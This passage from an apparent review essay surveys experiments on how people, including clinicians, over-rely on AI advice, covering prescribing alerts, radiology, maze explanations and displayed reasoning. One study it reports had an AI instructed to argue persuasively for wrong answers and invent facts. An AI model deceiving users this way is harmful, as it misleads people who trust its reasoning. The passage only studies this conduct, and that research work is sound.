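People with access to AI nearly stopped answering "I don't know" in every version, including the one in which they never asked for advice. Without stakes, access to AI lowered the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the experiment that measured confidence, it raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

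With these stakes, answering makes money on average only if a person has a better than even chance of being right. In Experiment 2, participants with AI were right on 17% of the questions and wrong on about 81%, so they lost about 6.4 cents per question. Those without AI lost about 1.3 cents. Both groups would have done better by declining every question.

The stakes did change behavior in Experiment 3, where participants asked for advice on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27 and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. From such results, Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their capacity to use it. They are right that lack of capacity doesn't stop people from declining to answer, since anyone can write "I don't know" without remembering the answer. But stakes raised the share of such responses by only 1 to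 6 percentage points when AI was available. Most people who answered wrongly may have believed the AI and so had no reason to decline.

Marcoccia's team also argue that people's deference can't have been sensible because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, these newer models were often right on all but the hardest. People who expect an AI to know more about a film than they vaguely remember will therefore often be correct, and following a usually reliable source can be reasonable. The experiments do show that people expected this of an unnamed AI without being told how accurate it was. This expectation also led some of them to give up their own right answers, although lenient scoring may have inflated the effect. For example, "a car" counted as a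 right answer to a question about which vehicle a character drives, so people without AI could score with a vague guess.

### Feedback without pay

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback alone. Psychology students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers told the AI (GPT-4.5) which answer to argue for. It was right in all of the first four conversations for some students, in half of them for others, and in none for the rest. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how readily each student accepted its advice. The instructions warned everyone that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically.

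The AI's record made little difference when students weren't told the right answers. In an experiment with 128 students, 90% adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation if it had always been right before, and 89% did so if it had always been wrong. In a similar experiment in which students learned the right answer after each conversation, the figures were 95% and 61%.

Those students had been unsure about the fifth question from the start. In a third experiment, with 420 students, the researchers chose a question that each student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The AI always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many of the students who talked with it changed their minds.

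| AI's record in the first four conversations | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 38% | 67% |
| Always wrong | 48% | 21% |

This experiment avoids a weakness of the puzzle studies. The students had already given the right answer, so the AI almost certainly caused any switch to the wrong one. Without feedback, nearly half gave up a right answer they had felt sure of and accepted the answer of an AI that had been wrong every time.

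Feedback made students much harder to mislead if the AI had been unreliable, and much easier to mislead if it had been reliable. They seem to have learned how far to trust this adviser rather than how to examine an argument. Trusting an adviser with a good record is sensible, but it gives no protection when a system that has always been right makes its first serious error.

The AI's arguments also made its wrong advice more persuasive, even though they gave students something to check. Among students who saw only a message presenting the wrong answer as correct, with no reasons, 17% adopted it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with the AI. The researchers had told the AI to be as persuasive as it could and allowed it to invent facts, so an ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake may persuade fewer people.

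Students could sometimes tell when the adviser was wrong. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, it persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The students had felt confident about these questions. On questions they were unsure about, Jones and colleagues found no such difference. People seem to notice errors mainly on subjects they already know something about, where they have less reason to ask for advice.

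### What incentives reveal

In Shaw and Nave's Study 3, participants given pay and feedback rejected wrong advice 22 percentage points more often, so at least that much of the acceptance was not due to inability. Pay and feedback also raised accuracy without AI from 42.4% to 64.2%, so many unpaid participants could have solved more puzzles than they did.

It is less clear whether the pay or the feedback did this. In the experiments by Marcoccia's team, small stakes without feedback had modest effects. In those by Jones and colleagues, feedback without pay had large effects when the AI had always been wrong. But students whose adviser was wrong half of the time, as the AI in Shaw and Nave's study was, adopted its final answer almost as often with feedback (80%) as without (88%). The paid participants in Study 3 also had little chance to learn, because if they consulted the chatbot on half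 of the six puzzles for which they had it, they found out only about three times whether its advice was right.

Some people followed wrong advice even though they were probably able to solve the puzzle and had a reason to. Paid participants solved 64.2% of puzzles alone but 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, and inability is a poor explanation for the 19-point gap. Those who followed the wrong advice may never have noticed a problem, or they may have known an error was possible but decided it wasn't worth looking for. Leaving aside the lottery, someone who thinks the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time expects to gain at most about 2 cents by checking an answer worth 20 cents, whereas solving the puzzle without a chatbot would earn her the full 20 cents.

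Varying the pay for checking can't fully distinguish people who are unwilling to check from people who don't notice that they need to, because the value of checking depends on how likely a person thinks an error is. A better test would tell some participants the true error rate and vary the pay separately. If participants who knew that half of the answers were wrong checked much more for the same pay, those who weren't told had probably underestimated the need to check.

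The small stakes also limit what these experiments imply for larger decisions. If advice has a 1% chance of containing an error that would cost a patient $10,000, her expected loss is $100, thousands of times more than those 2 cents. She might well check advice that a participant in these studies would accept unchecked. Higher stakes would help her less if she didn't suspect an error or didn't know enough medicine to find it.

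### Errors that nobody planted

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than a good chatbot is on ordinary questions. This makes the total number of accepted errors unrealistically high, but people might catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, as happens when they search images for rare targets. They would also have better reason to trust the AI.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using the AI's own mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this with 122 questions that it classes as low-confidence. It reports that the AI was right on 46 of them and wrong on 76. Showing people the AI's top two answers made them much more accurate on the 46, but gave no meaningful gain on the 76, where they adopted a wrong AI answer more often than not. So people also accept errors that researchers didn't plant, although these were again questions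 on which the AI did badly.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which summarizes the results, notes that the losses occurred in decisions, while content creation tasks showed gains. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss, which left open whether newer AI would close the gap.

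The same researchers have since published a successor that covers only generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew 1,955 results from 420 papers. They express differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

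The gap has not closed, but the two figures don't show that it has grown, because they come from different tasks and AI systems. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow the comparison with AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

In the 2024 analysis, people with AI typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two. They would have matched it by accepting all of its advice, so where people made the final decision, their departures from the advice must have done more harm than good. The gap therefore doesn't prove that people defer to AI too much. When people were the stronger of the two, they typically did better with AI than either did alone. People seem to have trouble telling good advice from bad, which can lead them to accept too much of it in one experiment and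 too little in another.

Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment closer to the patient's situation, in which members of the public used AI to identify the condition in ten medical scenarios and decide what to do about it. The AI systems did well alone, but people who used them did worse, and no better than people who relied on their usual sources. Some of the errors may therefore arise in the conversation, for example if people leave out a symptom or miss the useful part of a reply. The patient with the worn knee could make these mistakes even with a chatbot that makes no errors.

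None of these experiments had people trade one goal for another, so they don't show whether the patient would notice that a chatbot had put relief above eight weeks of income.

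## Experiments with clinicians and other professionals

Members of the public may accept wrong advice because they know too little to judge it or have little at stake. Doctors know more about their subject and are responsible for what happens to their patients. If knowledge or responsibility makes people examine advice more closely, experiments with professionals should show it.

### Prescribing with faulty alerts

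In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues had 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each case came with a list of medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The students had to prescribe every medicine on the list except any they believed to be unsafe.

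In a third of the cases, the software warned about the dangerous medicine. In another third, it missed the dangerous medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one. In the remaining cases, it gave no alerts, and the students knew this. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error means following a wrong recommendation.

| | Missed the dangerous medicine | Left out the safe medicine |
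|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49% | 7% |
| Correct alerts | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong alerts | 78% | 64% |

The students missed 78 dangerous medicines in every 100 cases when the system was faulty, but they missed 49% without any alerts, so the faulty system accounts for only about 29 of the 78. It accounts for nearly all of the safe medicines they left out. Correct alerts helped enough that, at these rates and leaving false alerts aside, the students would miss fewer dangerous medicines with the system than without it, even if it failed in half of all cases.

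The students had what they needed to catch the errors. They could open a standard drug reference directly from each alert or from the prescribing screen. The instructions told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check. They had no time limit.

### Longer lists and harder checks

If people fail to check because they have too much to keep track of, they should make more mistakes when there is more to check. The simple cases had three medicines and six pieces of information in total, while the complex ones had eight medicines and seventeen pieces of information. When the alerts were wrong, students missed the dangerous medicine in 79% of the simple cases and 75% of the complex ones. Interrupting them with a dose calculation made no significant difference either. Lyell and colleagues also cite an experiment in which harder cases made general practitioners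 less accurate when they had no advice, but no more likely to follow wrong advice.

A second analysis of the prescribing experiment, published in 2018, tested whether a high mental load led to the errors. Students who missed the dangerous medicine had experienced a significantly lower load than those who caught it. For false alerts, there was no difference in load. The result for the missed medicine fits better with students having made less effort, or having seen no need for more, than with their having been overwhelmed. Noticing something odd could also have raised the load by giving students more to think about.

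A review by two members of the same team supports the capacity explanation. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, examined 40 papers, six of them from health care, and rated how hard it was in each task to check whether the automation was right. They found automation bias even when people did only one task, typically in diagnosis and where checking was hard. Researchers who study how people work with machines had mostly believed that the bias arises only when people do several tasks at once. However, few of the papers reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition, and tasks where checking is hard probably differ from the others in other ways too.

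The two results are compatible if performance depends on how hard each check is rather than how many there are. To check a medicine, a student compares its entry in the reference with the patient's conditions and other medicines. Adding five medicines means more comparisons, but most of them are no harder. In an earlier experiment, Bailey and Scerbo made the checking itself harder. Participants did worse when they watched raw numbers and had to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading than when they watched gauges with the danger zone marked.

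The prescribing experiment is therefore good evidence that a longer list doesn't necessarily make people more dependent on advice. It is weaker evidence about advice that rests on a single argument too complicated to hold in mind. Lyell's team also concede that their complex cases may not have been complex enough, because even without alerts the students did about as well on them as on the simple ones.

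### Looking without detecting

In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera used software that logged when students opened a drug reference and for how long. They used these logs to distinguish students who never opened it from those who opened it and still made a prescribing error. They excluded cases with interruptions.

Eleven of the 120 students never opened the reference, and significantly fewer opened the entry for the dangerous medicine when the system had failed to flag it than when there were no alerts. The students seem to have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the medicine was safe.

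Students often made errors even after opening the right entry. Of those who opened it, 35% missed the danger when they had no alerts, and 46% missed it when the alerts were wrong. Of those who opened the entry that contradicted a false alert, 46% still left out the safe medicine. Requiring everyone to open the source would therefore leave many of the errors in place.

Among students who opened the reference, those who missed the danger spent 25% of their time on the case reading the reference, and those who caught the danger spent 28%. The difference is about six seconds in a simple case, which took a median of 2 minutes 45 seconds. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think it very likely that reduced checking caused errors, but a student who already suspects a problem will also read for longer.

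The times also suggest that students did about the same amount of checking however many medicines a case involved. They spent 34% of their time reading the reference in simple cases and 20% in complex ones, which took about twice as long. Multiplying these shares by the median times gives a rough estimate of 55 seconds of reading for three medicines and 63 seconds for eight. The students could have read for longer, so they may have judged that more reading wasn't worth the effort.

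Trained professionals can also miss something they look directly at. In a 2013 experiment, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla into one set of scans. Twenty of the radiologists did not report the gorilla, although eye-tracking showed that most of them had looked directly at it. The experiment did not involve AI, but AI advice can also give a doctor something specific to look for. The surgeon treating the patient's knee might examine a scan for the damage an AI has flagged and miss a second problem visible on the same scan.

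A person may also detect an error and still follow the advice, and this failure is the hardest to observe. Suppose a student reads that a medicine is safe and leaves it out anyway. An experimenter can't tell from the log whether she misread the entry or understood it and thought obeying the alert was more cautious. Her instructions were to believe the reference over the alert, which makes deliberate deference less likely but doesn't rule it out. The experimenter could find out by asking after each case whether the advice had seemed wrong.

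### Errors of scope

Some advice is misleading because it covers only part of the decision a professional faces. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) tested a tool that recommends whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. Its recommendations are based on the severity of the COVID-19 and don't account for emergencies caused by the cancer or its treatment. Two of the ten invented cases involved such emergencies, and the tool would wrongly recommend sending those patients home.

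Before seeing any explanation, 11 of the 23 health professionals found the tool's score, shown on a colored bar, convincing enough to accept or reject its recommendation. For the last five cases, they also saw which of the patient's features had contributed to the score. Wysocki and colleagues found that these explanations reduced automation bias in some respects but did little to help people understand the tool's limits. This is unsurprising, since a chart of what contributed to a score can't show an emergency that the tool didn't account for.

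### Experience

Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong AI advice in a 2023 experiment on mammograms by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. The 27 radiologists assigned each image to a standard category for how suspicious it looked, and saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
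|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced when the suggestion was wrong, but they still got more than half of those images wrong. The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so the difference in accuracy between the two overstates how much harm the wrong suggestions did.

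Experienced radiologists may have rejected a wrong suggestion because they could see the right category at a glance, rather than because they checked more carefully. If so, experience makes checking take less effort and errors easier to notice, but only for the kinds of image a radiologist knows well.

In a 2024 analysis of 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI, Feiyang Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much the AI helped or harmed accuracy. This finding is compatible with Dratsch's result, because an average over mostly good advice can hide a difference that appears only when the advice is wrong. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on patient safety, calls the evidence on experience conflicting.

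Clinicians' confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and less burdened, even when they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification.

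Professionals may also lose some of their skill if they rely on AI for long. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After the doctors had made extensive use of AI that points out possible growths, their rate of finding precancerous growths without it fell from 28% to 22%. The study compared results over time in ordinary practice, so something else, such as a change in the patients, may have contributed.

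Still, most research finds that overall performance is better with decision support, as Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) note in *Automation bias*. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, a net reduction of about 9 errors per 100 scans. Automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes, or fewer than 2 errors per 100 scans.

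### Combining two opinions

Professionals can also give good advice too little weight. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, although the clinical history did. The predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

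According to Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologists made two mistakes when they combined the AI's predictions with their own readings. They gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated them as independent of their own readings, although both were based on the same images.

A made-up example shows how these mistakes interact. Suppose 10% of such patients have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist's own reading, taken alone, would multiply the odds by 4, and the AI's prediction would multiply them by 9. If the two were independent, the combined odds would be

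1/9 × 4 × 9 = 4

which is a probability of 80%. But if the AI's prediction already reflects everything she saw, her reading adds nothing. The correct odds are then 1/9 × 9 = 1, or 50%.

Suppose she treats her reading and the AI's evidence as independent and also counts the AI's evidence at half strength, multiplying by √9 = 3 instead of 9. Her odds are then 1/9 × 4 × 3 = 4/3, or 57%. This is close to the correct 50% because her two mistakes nearly cancel. If her own reading had pointed the other way and divided the odds by 4, she would arrive at 1/12, or 8%, while the correct answer would still be 50%. So the mistakes distort her estimate most when she and the AI disagree, which is when a second opinion should be most useful.

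However much she knows about lungs, she can't solve this problem without knowing how much of the AI's evidence she has already seen, which is hard to judge from a single prediction. The patient with the worn knee faces the same difficulty if her doctor and her chatbot agree, because both may be relying on the same trial.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, assigning each case to either a radiologist or the AI is usually better than having them work on it together. This would save effort, but no human would scrutinize the AI's cases.

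### Training and responsibility

Training in the use of AI did not prevent overreliance in a randomized trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025). The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

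Physicians who received only sound recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. As in Dratsch's experiment, no group worked without AI, so this figure combines the harm from wrong recommendations with the loss of helpful ones. The training didn't make physicians immune to wrong recommendations, but the trial can't show whether it helped because there was no untrained group.

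In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked participants to select job applicants using a dashboard that showed an AI's analysis of the applications. The researchers gave one group general information about the system, warned another that it could make errors, and told a third that they were responsible for the decision. By the researchers' measures, the warning about errors increased checking, but stressing responsibility did not. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants.

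*Check the box!* reports results for the first task that give some idea of what the extra checking involved. "Detail pages" here means the more detailed views on the dashboard's second level.

| | General information | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 33 | 32 |
| Seconds on the second level | 234 | 121 | 207 |
| Seconds on its detail pages | 48 | 74 | 55 |
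| Clicks on its detail pages | 12 | 22 | 15 |

The group that knew about possible errors spent more time on the details but much less on the second level itself. They seem to have shifted their attention more than increased it. Times varied greatly within each group, so the exact figures are unreliable.

These results favor the explanation that people don't notice the need to check. Someone responsible for a decision has a reason to get it right, but if she believes the system is accurate, she may think following it is the responsible thing to do.

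Telling people they are responsible also gives them only a weak form of responsibility. In a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students made fewer errors with an automated aid if they expected to have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy. In an earlier flight-simulator study by the same researchers, holding professional pilots accountable made no clear difference, perhaps because they already felt accountable. Pilots who reported feeling more accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway.

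### Treatment decisions without a clear answer

Professionals also face decisions in which nobody can say at the time which option is best. Treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is an example. Doctors have to decide how much fluid to give, when to start drugs that raise blood pressure and when to remove fluid. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and the drugs can disturb the heart's rhythm. Guidelines don't settle what is best for every patient.

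Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied how AI affects the reasoning behind these decisions. They observed and interviewed six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while using several AI interfaces on complex cases. The interfaces combined eight kinds of information, such as unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done for similar patients and a recommended plan.

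Some information helped the physicians resolve contradictions, some led them to consider alternatives, and some led them to prefer a particular plan. They valued information that suited the decision they were making and added to what they knew. Sivaraman and colleagues argue that conventional recommendations are often least useful to experts when they are most accurate, because those cases are straightforward.

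Giving people separate pieces of information, rather than a recommendation, may also leave them more room to reflect. One of the interfaces predicted a patient's risk of needing a further drug under whichever plan the physician selected. The physician could then decide how much that risk mattered, whereas in a recommended plan the risk has already been weighed against everything else. The patient with the worn knee could similarly ask for the likely results of each treatment without a recommendation.

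The study doesn't show that this leads to better decisions. Thinking aloud in front of a researcher may itself make people reason more carefully, and the results were hard to score because there was no right answer. The doctors also largely shared one aim, the patient's survival, and were uncertain mainly about how to achieve it, so the study offers little evidence about choices in which people want different things.

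### Real patients, queues and liability

Participants are probably less careful in simulated cases than they would be at work, because nobody can be harmed. Lyell and colleagues told their students to act as if they were treating real patients, but gave each student two movie vouchers regardless of performance.

*Black Box Warning* cites a study of records from real practice in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of an irregular heart rhythm in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment. The medical students followed a much higher share of false alerts, 64%. But the clinicians had more experience, and a heart tracing is a familiar test that they can read directly, so the difference can't be attributed to real stakes alone.

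Other features of real work make checking harder. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. The prescribing experiment had none of these conditions. The medical students had one case at a time and nobody waiting. The alerts were wrong in half of the cases where they appeared, so students who used the reference had many chances to discover that the system was unreliable.

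A doctor who might have to defend a decision in court has a reason to check it, but she may also find it easier to defend following an alert than overriding one. If she suspects the alert is wrong, she may still follow it to protect herself, even when overriding it would be better for the patient. Researchers can't measure how often this happens in a simulation without lawsuits, or from hospital records unless doctors write down the doubts they didn't act on.

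## Experiments on making people check more

Researchers have trained people and told them that they are responsible for a decision. They have also tried to change how the advice reaches people by making explanations easier to check, displaying the AI's reasoning, making people think before they see an answer, and having AI look for mistakes in AI advice.

### Explanations that take less effort to check

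In most experiments up to 2023, people who saw an AI's explanation accepted its wrong answers at least as often as people who saw only its answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues suspected that checking those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task alone. They tested this with the mazes that Boyacı and colleagues later adapted for their model.

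Each maze had four exits, only one of them correct. The AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it closely would find the mistake. During practice, but not during the test, participants learned whether their answers were right.

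| Study | Participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size; highlighted path or no explanation | The path reduced overreliance only in large mazes |
| 2 | 340 | Highlighted path or written directions | Less overreliance with the highlighted path in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286 | How clearly the explanation exposed an error | No overreliance with the clearest version |
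| 4 | 114 | 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer | Less overreliance for 50 cents |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up for an explanation | More in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions |

The five studies had 731 participants in total. The figures in the table add up to more because Studies 2 and 3 reused data from earlier studies.

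The small mazes were 10 squares wide and the large ones 50. Solving a large maze takes a long search, but following a highlighted line through it is still fairly quick. Written directions describe the same path, but the reader has to trace every step on the maze. People who received written directions overrelied on the AI about as much as people who received no explanation.

In the clearest version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But even if 18% of people sometimes accepted such errors, a group this small would include none of them about one time in twenty.

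Study 4 changed only the pay, so it helps separate the effect of pay from that of feedback, which Shaw and Nave's experiment combined. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a right one was worth 50 cents instead of one cent. The highlighted path seems to have helped more than the raise, with estimated effects of 2.47 and 0.93, but this comparison is rough because the estimates come from separate statistical models.

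In Study 5, participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The offer changed after each choice until it approached the amount at which they preferred neither option. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions, a difference worth just under 2 cents.

These results support the idea that people are often able to check but unwilling to make the effort. Participants who checked more for 50 cents could have checked just as much for 1 cent. The blue line is less clear evidence, because it makes an error easy to notice as well as easy to confirm.

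### Hard to solve, easy to check

In 2024, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They gave 200 people decisions of widely varying difficulty, along with feature-based explanations, which show how features of a case contributed to the AI's prediction. The explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when decisions were easy. This benefit disappeared as the decisions became harder, and the explanations may have increased overreliance when the decisions were hardest.

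Separating how hard a problem is to solve from how hard an answer is to check resolves most of the conflict. A large maze is hard to solve, but a highlighted path through it is easy to check, because each step either crosses a wall or doesn't. A feature-based explanation can't be checked this way. If a chatbot tells a patient that her age counted heavily in favor of surgery, she still has to know how heavily age should count, which she would also need to know to decide alone.

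| Task and explanation | Solving | Checking | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, highlighted path | Hard | Easy | Reduced |
| Large maze, written directions | Hard | Hard | None |
| Hard decision, feature-based | Hard | Hard | None, or increased |
| Easy decision, feature-based | Easy | Easy | Reduced |
| Small maze, highlighted path | Easy | Easy | None |

The results in the last two rows still conflict. One possible reason is that Vasconcelos and colleagues kept only small mazes that all six of their pilot testers had solved, so there may have been little overreliance to reduce.

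A good explanation makes checking more worthwhile by reducing the effort it takes and raising the chance of catching an error. An explanation that requires the same knowledge as the decision itself does neither. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) describes two studies, with different methods and tasks, in which people often relied on AI appropriately for easy decisions but overrelied on it much more for hard ones. Zhang and Reicherts argue that people have little choice but to accept a recommendation if they are very unsure of the answer and the recommendation doesn't help them understand the decision. People in this position are closer to being unable to check than unwilling to.

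For the patient with the worn knee, the closest equivalent to a highlighted path would be a link from "80%" to the sentence in the trial report that gives the figure, with the participants' ages beside it. She could check that in a minute. Most advice comes with nothing similar. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos says developers have few kinds of explanation that are much less work to verify than the task is to do by hand.

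### Displayed reasoning

Many chatbots now write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. Users may see the steps themselves, a summary or only labels such as "evaluating". In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this display encourages people to defer to AI because it resembles human deliberation and makes the system seem like a capable thinker. They add that the steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They would therefore discourage people from asking models for their reasons.

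Their paper contains no experiment, and the recommendation goes further than the argument supports. The patient can still catch the chatbot's error about the 80% chance of relief by comparing what it wrote with the table, regardless of how it produced the text. Unfaithful reasoning is poor evidence about how a model works, but it can still contain an argument that a person can check.

Whether people check AI advice seems to depend on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI answered six correctly. Each participant saw the AI's answer alone or with one of three additions.

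| What participants saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the people who saw the AI's explanations did better than the 60% they would have scored by accepting every answer. The explanations raised accuracy by 24 percentage points compared with the answer alone. About 16 of these points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones, so the explanations mainly helped people recognize good advice. People who saw them still left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

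A more accurate AI would change the comparison. If people kept accepting 89.2% of the AI's right answers and correcting 47.5% of its wrong ones, they would outperform it only if it was right less than about 81% of the time. If the AI was right 95% of the time, they would score about 87%.

Explanations did not help with visual puzzles in which people had to find the missing panel in a pattern. In an experiment with 100 people, accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, and nothing that Cohen and colleagues added to the AI's answer made a significant difference. In a smaller experiment, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

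Wang, Ma and colleagues found a similar split in *GRAPHIONALE* (2026) when they turned AI rationales into diagrams that linked premises to conclusions and distinguished support from objections. The 204 participants answered 15 questions. After each answer, they read a rationale as text or as a diagram and could then change their answer. Five of the rationales argued for wrong answers.

On hard verbal puzzles, people who saw diagrams followed wrong reasoning about 20 percentage points less often than people who read the same content as text. On easy verbal puzzles, the format made no significant difference. On visual puzzles, people with diagrams corrected errors about 23 percentage points less often and also rejected more right answers. A diagram of an argument lets the reader inspect one inference at a time, but a reader checking claims about shapes has to keep looking back at the puzzle.

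Participants preferred the format that worked less well for them. They were more satisfied with text on verbal puzzles and with diagrams on visual ones. A company that chooses a display by asking users which they like could therefore pick the one that leads them to miss more errors.

The wrong rationales in this experiment may have been unusually easy to catch, because the researchers had the model argue for wrong answers they had picked at random. In their test of 60 such rationales, half drew wrong conclusions from valid evidence, 43% contained false or otherwise faulty evidence, and 17% left out something essential. Rationales for right answers had almost none of these flaws. When a model makes a mistake of its own, its rationale may contain fewer signs of error.

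Reasons can also persuade people when there is little to check them against. For example, nobody can confirm that an innovation proposal is promising by tracing a path or comparing two entries in a table. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on research with 228 experienced evaluators of such proposals. AI that explained its reasoning may have led them to worse decisions than AI that only gave recommendations.

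### Cognitive forcing

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can see or accept the AI's advice. Doctors already use checklists and deliberate pauses this way to prevent diagnostic errors. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing with AI advice on 199 online participants.

Participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

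With the simple designs, participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, they first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds or give their own answer. The forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
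| Followed the AI when it was wrong about the source | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the main source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people had lost by seeing its advice. Forcing neither taught people nor paid them, so some of the people who followed wrong advice in the simple designs must have been able to do better. For the whole decision, including the choice of replacement, forcing did not significantly reduce overreliance, as people followed the wrong suggestion 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without it.

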